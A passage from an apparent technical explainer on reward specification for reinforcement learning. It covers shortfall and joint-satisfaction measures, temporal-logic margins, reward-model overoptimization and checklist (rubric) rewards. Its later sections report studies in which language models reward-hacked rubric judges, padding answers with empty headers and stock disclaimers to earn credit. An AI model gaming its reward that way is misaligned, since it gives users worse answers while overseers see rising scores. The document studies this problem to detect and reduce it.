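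SAW did less well on Zhai and colleagues' database task. Adding it to GDPO lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model but raised it from 71.6% to 72.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The results for CorrGRPO, SA-MRPO and MRTPO come from the groups that developed those methods. The largest model in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

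## Measuring how far a strategy is from the requirements

When a system misses a requirement, its designer usually wants to know by how much, because a narrow miss may only call for more training, while a large one may mean that the reward or the threshold is wrong. The total reward is available at every stage of training, but it seldom measures how far the system is from the requirement.

### What a score needs before it can show a distance

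To read a distance from a score, the designer has to know which value meets the requirement and what one unit of the score means. If the score covers several requirements, a surplus on one must not cancel a shortfall on another.

The courier robot's care score passes this test on its own. Its threshold is 3, so a score of 2 is one point short, and the company can find out what a point means by checking how many parcels arrive damaged at each score. The weighted sum of speed and care doesn't pass. With equal weights, Fast scores 5 and Middling scores 4, although only Middling meets both requirements. If the company set a minimum total that Middling met, Fast would meet it too.

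Totals can also change when the task doesn't. Suppose every delivery takes 100 steps and an engineer adds a reward of 1 at each step. Fast now scores 105 and Middling 104. The strategies keep their order and nobody has asked the robot for anything new, but Middling has gone from 80% of the best total to 99% of it. (If deliveries vary in length, the extra reward does change the task, because the robot earns more by taking longer.)

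### Five measures for the courier

The shortfall on component i is max(0, cᵢ − Vᵢ), where cᵢ is the threshold and Vᵢ the strategy's value. A designer can report the shortfalls one by one or only the largest. A third option is the straight-line distance from the value vector to the nearest point of the target set:

distance = √(shortfall₁² + shortfall₂² + … + shortfall_d²)

The nearest point raises each component below its threshold to that threshold and leaves the others unchanged, so a surplus never reduces the distance. The gap to the ideal point uses the best reachable values instead of the thresholds. The fifth measure is the joint satisfaction rate.

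The table gives these measures for thresholds of (3, 3). It includes Clumsy, the strategy that Middling dominates.

| Strategy | Average scores | Shortfalls | Largest shortfall | Distance to target set | Distance to ideal point | Joint satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0% |
| Careful | (0, 10) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0% |
| Middling | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 100% |
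| Clumsy | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 10.6 | 0% |
| Coin flip | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 0% |

The largest shortfall and the distance to the target set are equal here because no strategy misses both thresholds. They differ when a strategy misses several thresholds. For example, a strategy that is 2 points short on each of 15 components has a largest shortfall of 2 but a distance of 7.7.

The distance to the ideal point measures room for improvement, not compliance with the requirements. Middling meets both requirements but is 8.5 away from the ideal point. If engineers built a motor that allowed a speed score of 20, that distance would grow to 17.1 even if Middling drove exactly as before.

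The coin flip's average is inside the target set, so its distance is 0. But each delivery is 3 points away from the set, so the joint satisfaction rate is 0% and the average distance per delivery is 3. For any convex target set, the average distance of the episodes is at least as large as the distance of their average. A reported distance is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the averaging was done before or after measuring distance.

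Straight-line distance also combines points of speed with points of care, which makes sense only if falling one point short is equally serious for both. Suppose the company rescored care from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 30. Clumsy's distance would rise from 1 to 10. A strategy with original scores of (1, 3) would stay at a distance of 2, so it is further away than Clumsy on the old scale but nearer on the new one. Dividing each shortfall by its threshold removes the units, but a threshold of 0, such as a limit of no collisions, can't be used as a divisor. This method also assumes that missing any threshold by a third is equally bad. Listing the shortfalls separately avoids that assumption.

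Part of a distance may be unavoidable. With thresholds of (6, 6), no strategy for the courier meets both on average, and the weights that prove the conflict also limit how close any strategy can get. If M is the highest weighted sum that any strategy reaches, every strategy's distance from the target set is at least

(w₁c₁ + … + w_dc_d − M) ÷ √(w₁² + … + w_d²).

With weights of ½ and ½, this is (6 − 5) ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.4. The coin flip is short by 1 on each component, so its distance is also 1.4, and no strategy can average any closer. Middling's distance is 2.8, half of which is avoidable.

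### Steering the average towards the target set

Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, use this distance to control a system as well as to judge it. Their method builds on David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability, which concerns repeated games with several scores. The system keeps a running average of all the reward vectors it has received and corrects its course when that average leaves the target set:

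1. Each time the system returns to a fixed reference state, it compares the running average with the target set.
2. If the average is inside, the system may act in any way until its next return.
3. If the average is outside, the system finds the nearest point of the target set and the direction u that leads there.
4. Until its next return, it follows a strategy that does best on the single reward u₁r₁ + … + u_dr_d.

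When the target set consists of thresholds, the direction is proportional to the shortfalls. Each component's weight is therefore its current shortfall, which is zero if the component already reaches its threshold.

For the courier, the reference state is the depot. Suppose the thresholds are (3, 3) and the robot picks Fast whenever it has a free choice. Its first delivery gives an average of (10, 0), which falls below the threshold only on care, so the second delivery uses Careful and the average becomes (5, 5). Two more deliveries with Fast bring it to (7.5, 2.5), and another with Careful brings it to (6, 4). Each new delivery has less weight in the average than the one before had when it was added. After n deliveries the shortfall is at most 3/n, so it shrinks towards zero.

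The guarantee also holds when the environment contains other agents whose behaviour nobody can predict. For a convex target set, Mannor and Shimkin show that the system can steer its average into the set exactly when, for every direction, it can secure a weighted average at least as high as the lowest weighted sum in the set. If this condition fails for some direction, an opponent can keep the average a fixed distance away. The method can also handle a component to maximise, by steering towards the most demanding threshold on that component that the system's current estimates allow.

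The guarantee depends on the system always returning to the reference state within a limited expected time, whatever anyone does. It does not cover a courier that can fall into a canal and stay there. One version of the method may also need many learners, because it trains a separate one for each of a finite set of directions, and the upper bound on their number grows exponentially with the number of components. With 15 components, halving the permitted error multiplies that bound by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Another version trains one learner at a time on the current direction.

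Mannor and Shimkin give the example of a temperature regulator whose heater always overshoots the permitted range and whose cooler always undershoots it. Switching between them brings the average temperature into the range, but the temperature itself is never within it. To limit the temperature at each moment, they suggest adding a component that is 1 whenever the temperature is outside its limits and 0 otherwise, and steering the average of that component towards 0. The courier company could do the same with a component that is 1 whenever a delivery misses either threshold. The average of this component is 1 minus the joint satisfaction rate, so it is 0 for Middling and 1 for the coin flip.

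### Separate pass rates do not give the joint rate

Many evaluations report how often a system meets each requirement. These rates limit the joint satisfaction rate but don't determine it. If a system meets requirement i in a share pᵢ of episodes, then

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p_d)] ≤ joint rate ≤ the lowest pᵢ,

and the joint rate can't be below 0. The upper limit applies because an episode that meets everything also meets the hardest requirement. The lower limit applies because the number of episodes with a failure is at most the total number of failures.

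Ten requirements with pass rates of 90% each can have any joint pass rate from 0% to 90%. In 100 episodes, each requirement fails 10 times. If all ten fail in the same 10 episodes, the other 90 episodes meet every requirement. If each requirement fails in a different 10 episodes, no episode meets all ten. If the failures are independent, the joint pass rate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The range of possible joint rates narrows as the individual pass rates rise, but widens as requirements are added. Ten requirements with pass rates of 99% each have a joint rate between 90% and 99%. With 200 requirements, roughly Censi and colleagues' estimate for complete driving rules, pass rates of 99.9% each guarantee a joint rate of only 80%.

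Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, trained simulated robots on a reward of (1 − α) × the task reward + α × the number of safety constraints satisfied at that step. As α rose, the robots soon began to respect the constraints, but with too much weight on safety they became worse at the task. The mixed reward alone would have hidden this trade-off, so the researchers separately plotted the task reward, the safety reward and the violations of each constraint. They also plotted when violations happened, and found that the cart-pole exceeded its position and acceleration limits mostly while swinging the pole up. Like separate pass rates, average counts for each constraint don't show whether violations of different constraints fell in the same episodes.

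The remedy is to check all the requirements on the same episode and record whether it met every one, which adds one entry per episode. Recent work on language models does this inconsistently. The CorrGRPO paper does it for agents under attack, but the GDPO paper does not do it for mathematics.

Even a joint rate is an average over situations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each group of users, tasks or machines. A courier fleet with a joint rate of 95% might fail on 5% of deliveries in every neighbourhood, or on every delivery in one neighbourhood out of twenty.

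### How many episodes a test needs

A measured failure rate also depends on which episodes were in the test. If a strategy fails in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A test of 300 episodes without a failure therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate compatible with n episodes without a failure is 3/n. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without one.

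Rates in the middle of the range are uncertain too. If 90 of 100 test episodes meet every requirement, the true joint rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

Shortfalls have the same problem, especially when a strategy is close to a threshold. The courier's mixture of 70% Fast and 30% Careful has an expected care score of exactly 3, so its true shortfall is zero. But in about 46% of 100-delivery tests, the robot will choose Careful fewer than 30 times, and the test will show a shortfall. Training the robot to exceed the threshold by a small margin would prevent most of these false alarms.

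All these figures assume that the test resembles the conditions of use. More episodes on dry roads reduce the uncertainty about dry roads only.

### A signed margin for a whole run

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its formulas compare measured quantities with limits and join the comparisons with words such as "and", "always" and "eventually". Unlike formulas in linear temporal logic, which are only true or false, they also give each run a number called its robustness. This number is positive if the run meets the formula and negative if it breaks it, and its absolute value is larger the further the run is from the boundary between the two.

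A few rules are enough to calculate it:

| Part of the formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| a quantity f stays below a limit c | c − f |
| not X | the margin of X with its sign reversed |
| X and Y | the lower of the two margins |
| X or Y | the higher of the two margins |
| always X | the lowest margin of X at any time in the run |
| eventually X | the highest margin of X at any time in the run |

*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) works through an example in which a number s should eventually be between 5 and 10. The paper uses a closely related language in which formulas don't need time limits. In the example run, s takes the values 11, 6 and 7.

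| s | Margin below 10 | Margin above 5 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The margin for "eventually" is the highest entry in the last column, 2, so the run meets the requirement. If the requirement were that s always be between 5 and 10, the margin would be the lowest entry, −1, and the run would fail to meet the requirement.

For the courier, the formula "speed at least 3 and care at least 3" gives Middling a margin of 1, Clumsy −1 and Fast −3. A negative margin shows the size of the largest shortfall, and a positive margin shows the smallest surplus. Robustness therefore has a known zero point, and within one run a surplus on one requirement can't cancel a shortfall on another.

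Averaging margins over several runs brings back compensation, because high margins in some runs can offset failures in others. Li and colleagues maximise this average in training. A courier that scored (10, 10) on half of its deliveries and (2, 2) on the rest would have margins of 7 and −1. Its average margin would be 3, well above Middling's 1, even though it fails on half of its deliveries. The share of runs with a positive margin distinguishes the two.

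Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, report an average margin of 7.7, plus or minus 5.5, over 30 runs of a simulated car that has to settle 15 to 50 units behind an erratic driver. They describe the margin as consistently positive, but with that much variation, the average alone does not show this.

### Training a robot on the margin

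Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used the margin as the reward. They began with a simulated three-joint arm. In the easier task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the harder one, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared this reward with one made of fixed bonuses and penalties and with a weighted sum of distances, whose weights they tuned by grid search.

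The tuned weighted sum did about as well as the margin on the easier task, but the margin did considerably better on the harder one, where the fixed bonuses were too rare for the arm to learn anything useful. However, the researchers scored all results by the margin, which favours the system that trained on it. They justify this by noting that a positive margin guarantees that a run meets the specification.

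Their experiment with a physical robot used a more independent measure. A two-armed Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the gripper never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to stay closed until it got there and to stay open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each about six seconds long. The robot then succeeded in all ten trials, while a robot trained on a hand-tuned weighted sum never learned when to open its gripper. The contrast between the two rewards is clear, although ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

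### Mixed units

The Baxter formula combined positions in space with a gripper reading that runs from 0 to 100. The gripper's margins would have been on a very different scale from the others, so Li and colleagues rescaled them by hand. They warn that without rescaling, a system may work on only one part of the task, and they leave automatic rescaling to future work.

Kapoor and colleagues' version of the cart-pole also mixes a distance with an angle. Its formula requires the cart always to be within 0.1 of the centre and the pole always to be within 12° of vertical. Even a perfect run has a margin of only 0.1, because the cart's limit caps it. If the cart is 0.05 from the centre and the pole leans by 11°, the cart's margin is 0.05 and the pole's is 1 in degrees or 0.017 in radians. The cart therefore sets the minimum when the angle is measured in degrees, but the pole sets it when the angle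 is in radians.

The margin has the same sign in both cases, so the choice of units doesn't affect whether a run passes, but it does affect how close the run seems to failing and which requirement seems to be at fault. Dividing each margin by its limit removes this dependence on units. The cart has half of its permitted range left and the pole only 8%, so the pole is closer to failure. As with shortfalls, this treats equal percentages as equally serious.

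### When the minimum hides progress

If five requirements each have a margin of −1 and a strategy raises four of those margins to 0, the minimum stays at −1. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. The minimum correctly measures the worst miss, but using it as a training signal does not reward the system for the four improvements.

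They looked for a replacement that rewards such progress and still has the right sign. They also wanted it to lie between the lowest and highest margins, to scale with them, and to be smooth wherever one margin is clearly the lowest. They prove that any formula with all the properties on their list must sometimes fall when a requirement improves. Their own formula illustrates this. With one margin fixed at −1 and the setting they used in their experiment, it gives the following scores:

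| Other margin | Minimum | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.92 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.97 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.00 |

The score rises and then falls, although the margin on the second requirement keeps improving. The formula may help a system learn, but a tester who used it to measure distance would rank a run with margins of −1 and −0.6 above a run with margins of −1 and 1.

Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the new formula with the minimum and with an older formula based on averages. A simulated robot had to visit each of two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. Two routes were plausible, but the robot could physically follow only one. The table gives the share of 25 training runs that found that route at each of three levels of guidance from a hand-designed controller.

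| Formula for "and" | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Based on averages | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New formula | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The new formula met the requirements 20% to 25% sooner than the minimum did. Without guidance, however, the minimum found the right route in 21 runs and the new formula in only 15. With so few runs, that difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the minimum is unreliable.

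Another repair replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, which many optimisation methods need. Li and colleagues use

min(x₁, …, x_n) ≈ −(1/β) × log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βx_n)).

A higher β makes the approximation more accurate but less smooth. The approximation is never above the true minimum and at most log(n)/β below it. This error can change the sign of the result. Two requirements with margins of 0.1 have a true minimum of 0.1, but the approximation gives −0.59 for β = 1 and 0.03 for β = 10. A designer can train on the approximation and test with the exact minimum.

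### Similar scores, opposite behaviour

All the measures so far compare scores, but two strategies can have nearly equal value vectors and still choose different actions in every state. In Alice's two-state world, AB and BA choose different actions in both states, yet their values on Miura's first component are 4.74 and 5.26.

The designer can measure how differently two strategies behave by taking the absolute difference between their discounted visits to each combination of state and action, then adding up the results. AB and BA each have 10 discounted visits in total and never take the same action in the same state, so the distance between them is 20, the highest possible with a discount factor of 0.9. Their values differ by about 0.5 on each component.

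The difference in value on a component is at most the behavioural distance times the largest absolute reward on that component. Strategies with almost the same visits therefore have similar values unless some rewards are very large. Similar values don't imply similar visits, though, because different actions can earn the same reward.

Simpler behavioural measures can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose two courier strategies choose the same action in 999 of 1,000 states, but at the other, a busy crossing, one stops and the other doesn't. Counting states gives a difference of 0.1%, but if every route includes the crossing, the strategy that doesn't stop may cause an accident on most days.

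Requirements usually allow many ways of acting, so a distance in behaviour is not in itself a fault. Alice, for example, accepts AB and BA equally. The designer needs the shortfalls and the joint satisfaction rate to find out whether a strategy meets the written requirements. Behavioural distance is useful when somebody has supplied an example to imitate, or when conditions may change. Two couriers that go round the same block in opposite directions may have identical scores until roadworks close one side of a street. Differences in behaviour can also reveal problems that the reward doesn't measure.

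The KL penalty in language-model training also measures behavioural distance, but from the starting model rather than from the requirements. If the starting model broke most of the requirements, a trained model with a small KL divergence from it probably does too.

### Predicting each component separately

Final scores show that a strategy missed a requirement, but not where in the episode it went wrong. One way to find out is to predict each component's future total separately, as Roy and colleagues did for their game character. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues used such predictions as a diagnostic tool in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

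The predictions can give an early estimate of a shortfall. Suppose the courier earned its care points step by step. If it had collected 2 so far and expected another 0.5 without discounting, its forecast total would be 2.5, half a point below the threshold. The forecast's accuracy depends on the prediction's, so the designer should first compare past predictions with what the system went on to earn.

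MacGlashan and colleagues compared predicted rewards with the rewards that followed for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. Most of the predictions matched, but near the end of an episode the prediction for a successful landing stayed flat when it should have risen. They found that the simulator gave the landing reward only many steps after touchdown. The spacecraft's observations did not change during that time, so the system could not tell how long it had been on the ground. Adding a measure of the time since it stopped moving improved the predictions. The system also sometimes predicted a positive total for crashing, which is impossible because that component can only be a penalty. Forcing the prediction to be negative or zero made it easier to interpret, although the landings did not improve.

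The researchers also measured each component's influence: how much the system's next adjustment to its action would change if they removed that component. A component can have a high value but almost no influence. For example, if a robot earns 10 points for politeness whatever it does, those points raise its total but don't affect its choices.

Influence helped to explain why a two-legged robot on an obstacle course stood still early in training. The robot was rewarded for progress and penalised for falling, and an untrained robot falls far more often than it walks. The penalty therefore dominated its decisions, while the predicted reward for progress was close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues responded by starting the weight on falling at 0.01 and raising it to 1 during training. Across ten runs, the robots made significantly more progress early in training. Robots trained with the original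 weights also learned to walk eventually, so the change mainly saved time.

Learning several predictions is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method did clearly worse than ordinary training across eight simulated tasks, and it matched ordinary training only after the researchers changed how it learned. The method also requires a reward that is a weighted sum of components.

MacGlashan and colleagues stress that the predictions are the system's estimates and can be wrong. Even accurate predictions apply only to the current strategy. If the courier company doubled the weight on care, it could immediately recalculate each action's total, assuming that the robot otherwise drives as before. To find out how a retrained robot would score, the company would have to retrain it and measure its speed and care again.

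## When the reward misreports the distance

Shortfalls and joint satisfaction rates measure how far a strategy is from the requirements as the components score them. If a component is missing or badly chosen, a strategy can reach every threshold and still behave badly, as when the courier hits a pedestrian without jolting its parcel.

A reward can be a poor measure of the distance from the specified behaviour for four common reasons: a requirement has no component, a component measures a stand-in for what people want, training pushes a learned reward model beyond the range where it is reliable, or a requirement is too coarse to guide learning.

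### A requirement without a component

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, deliberately left requirements out of a reward. They simulated a factory with a 5-by-5 grid of machines, where up to eight agents each took an item to the machines it needed. The agents were also supposed to use only the right machines, stay on the paths and avoid collisions. One reward omitted these rules and gave 1 point for each finished task, minus 0.1 for each step. Agents trained on it learned to finish their items but kept breaking the rules, although they gained nothing by it. Adding penalties for each kind of violation reduced violations.

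The agents could, however, finish sooner by breaking another rule, which required them to freeze during an emergency signal. When six agents trained with all the penalties from the beginning, they obeyed the signal but failed to finish within the limit of 50 steps. When the researchers added most of the penalties halfway through training, the agents obeyed the signal and finished in time.

Ritz and colleagues could count the violations because they knew which requirements they had left out, whereas a designer who has forgotten a requirement wouldn't know to count violations of it.

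### A requirement that is too coarse

A reward can cover the right requirement and still give too little guidance. When Ritz and colleagues rewarded only completed items, with the same penalty per step, the agents' training did not converge.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe a subtler case. An agent has to reach a middle region and then a goal, but part of the middle region is a trap from which it can never reach the goal. The agent passes the check for the first stage as soon as it enters any part of the region, including the trap.

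Their method, AutoSpec, repairs such specifications automatically. The user describes a task as a series of regions to reach and areas to avoid. AutoSpec trains a strategy for each stage, and if a stage succeeds too rarely, it tries four repairs in this order:

1. Shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and add the places where runs failed to the areas to avoid.
2. Add a waypoint in the middle of the successful runs.
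3. Restrict the starting region to places from which runs succeeded.
4. Add a route through another region that is already in the specification.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested the repairs in small grid worlds, each with one fault. Removing a trap from the target region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%, and adding a waypoint on a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. Restricting the starting region raised it from 40% to 80%, though some of that gain may come from excluding starting points from which success was impossible. In randomly generated worlds with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, while computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

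Every run that meets the refined specification also meets the original one, so AutoSpec cannot make a task easier by dropping a requirement. It can add a requirement that the original left out only if breaking that requirement makes runs fail. It also needs some successful runs to learn from. With a learning algorithm that spread its practice over all the stages at once, the later stages never succeeded, so AutoSpec could not repair them.

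### Reward models pushed too far

A model trained on a learned reward can keep earning higher scores while its responses get worse. The log-sigmoid reward reduces this problem by flattening once a score is good enough. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead tried to find the score at which each component stops being useful and hold the component there during training.

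The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward combined METEOR and an intent score. METEOR is a formula that compares the wording of a reply with the line in the original conversation. The intent score comes from a learned classifier and is 1 if the reply has the same purpose as the original line, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They measured quality with an average of six other text statistics, three for overlap with the original line and three for diversity.

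They found the turning points in three steps:

1. They trained models on one component at a time, with five runs for each, and recorded both components and the quality throughout.
2. In both cases, quality rose and then fell. They called the component's value at the peak its "proxy point".
3. They fitted a surface that predicts quality from both components together, and took its highest point as the joint target.

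The training thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The joint target differed from the two separate peaks, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between the components. For example, suppose that quality peaks when two scores add up to 10, and that training on either score raises the other by half as much. When only one score is trained, it seems safe up to about 6.7, because the other is then only about 3.3. Holding both at 6.7 gives a total of about 13.3, well past the peak.

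The most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding both components at their targets. It used the adjustable multipliers of constrained reinforcement learning but allowed them to become negative, so training could also lower a component that was above its target.

This method produced better quality than a weighted sum, even when the sum used the best weights from ten runs. A version that set only minimum levels did almost as well, but its intent score drifted past the target. A third version maximised the weighted sum while keeping each component below its target. It was less stable, probably because it was rewarded for raising the same scores that its constraints limited.

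Setting the targets 10% lower made quality level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher pushed the components past the point where they were useful. Using each component's separate peak as its target also worked less well than using the joint peak. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained method held up better than the weighted sum, although one of its runs became unstable and its METEOR score fell below the target.

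Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets during a single run by trying a pair, measuring quality and moving towards better pairs. When they added BLEU as a third component, this search beat the weighted sum with a third of the total training steps. However, BLEU was also one of the six statistics in the quality measure, so this comparison was less independent than the others.

The quality measure is the main weakness of the study. The researchers chose it because it falls when training pushes the components too far, not because it matches human opinion. In one sample conversation, someone is upset about being rejected by a university, and a reply that began "What do you intend on doing in college?" tied for the highest quality score among the six methods' replies. The experiment shows that constraints can hold a combined reward near chosen levels, but people might set those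 levels differently.

### Checklist rewards

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer for a program to check. Developers can instead write a checklist, called a rubric, for each prompt. Another language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last earns 0.7. Some criteria describe faults, and a response earns their weight by avoiding them.

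*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained on checklists in medicine and science did significantly better than models trained on a judge's overall rating. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) finds that checklist training beat other automatic sources of feedback on most benchmarks, but warns that checklist scores align poorly with safety.

A checklist makes each requirement visible, but its total is still a weighted sum, so meeting several minor criteria can offset missing an important one. Each criterion can also measure a stand-in for its requirement. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a model can satisfy a criterion about consulting a healthcare provider by adding a stock disclaimer, without actually reasoning about safety.

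In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) documented a similar case during training. Many of their criteria were generic, such as "well-organized". Late in training, the model's responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied the criteria about structure but added little content. On science questions, every late response reached the length limit.

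### Higher scores without better answers

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science checklists, using the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on prompts from other datasets, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the responses.

For the largest model on medical prompts, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. If the stronger judge were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising too. Its errors could have changed as the responses changed, but the empty templates suggest that the responses did get worse.

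As a partial remedy, the researchers left out a random part of each checklist at every training step. They still scored all responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then earns a reward only on some steps. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Peak, full checklist | Late, full checklist | Late, about 30% left out | Late, about 50% left out |
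|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| | 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| | 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| | 4 billion | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| | 8 billion | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and hardly changed the peak. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

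Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same thing and each is dropped independently with 50% probability, all three are dropped on only 12.5% of steps. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%, and it gave better scores late in training at every model size on both tasks.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the checklist. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked the responses to 300 test prompts in each subject. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had credited for the first time since the previous checkpoint.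 They calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of these rejections come from ordinary judging errors, because a judge's random mistakes also show up as new credits. The rise in rejections with GPT-4o-mini is therefore better evidence of exploitation than their level. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical prompts.

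The judge's most common mistake was giving credit when a criterion required two things together and only one was present. This accounted for 33% of about 53,000 wrongly credited cases. So stating a joint requirement correctly in a criterion doesn't guarantee that the judge will enforce it.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

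One possible reason is the makeup of the checklists. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or something is absent. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and they did not test whether rebalancing the checklists would help.

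Researchers can also study exploitation by planting biases in the judge, so they know which shortcuts to look for. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for doing this. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing flaws in checklists before training begins.

### Whether several rewards catch each other's errors

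One argument for reward vectors is that several people should write a reward for the same task, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, a Manifund funding proposal by Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley, suggests treating each person's reward as one component and combining the components, for example by taking the minimum. The idea comes from software projects at NASA in the late 1980s, where separate teams wrote programs for the same task and compared the results.

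The benefit depends on the errors being independent. Suppose three people write rewards for the courier, and each reward has a 10% chance of overrating a given bad strategy. If the errors are independent, there is a 0.1% chance that all three overrate it. If half of each reward's errors come from a shared source, such as an ambiguous description of the task, that chance rises to about 5%.

The minimum is also more likely than a single reward to underrate a good strategy. If each of the three rewards independently has a 10% chance of underrating it, the minimum will do so 27% of the time. The median is wrong only when at least two rewards make the same error, which happens 2.8% of the time, whether the error is overrating or underrating. The proposal lists both formulas as candidates.

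Even when the three rewards have independent errors, training can find bad strategies that score well on all of them. If a learner tries 10,000 bad strategies and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, about ten will, and training will favour those ten.

The evidence for independence is limited. The proposal cites a 2023 analysis by Booth and colleagues of rewards written by practitioners, which suggests that strongly correlated errors are very unlikely. But the proposal describes a planned experiment and has no results of its own.

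Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, so a second judge could catch many of the first one's errors. However, the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They may have been wrong about different responses, but a model that learns to satisfy only half of a two-part criterion could probably get credit for it from both.

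The panel's reversal is stronger evidence against relying on more judges. Three models from different companies all changed their ratings of the responses when given the same checklist. Judges that share a checklist also share its omissions, so a useful cross-check needs a separately written specification. The title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, states that ensembles of learned reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

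### Checks from outside the reward

An outside check uses information that training did not, such as scores from a held-out evaluator, a judge that never supplies the training reward. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could use it only at checkpoints, but that was enough to reveal the decline. The training reward did not reveal it, averaging 98.0% with the full medical checklist and 97.6% with half of it left out.

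The evaluator should sometimes work without the checklist, since otherwise it will probably overlook whatever the checklist omits. Its judgments also stop being an independent check if developers use them to guide training. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, repeatedly used the quality measure to search for targets, so a fair final test would need a new measure.

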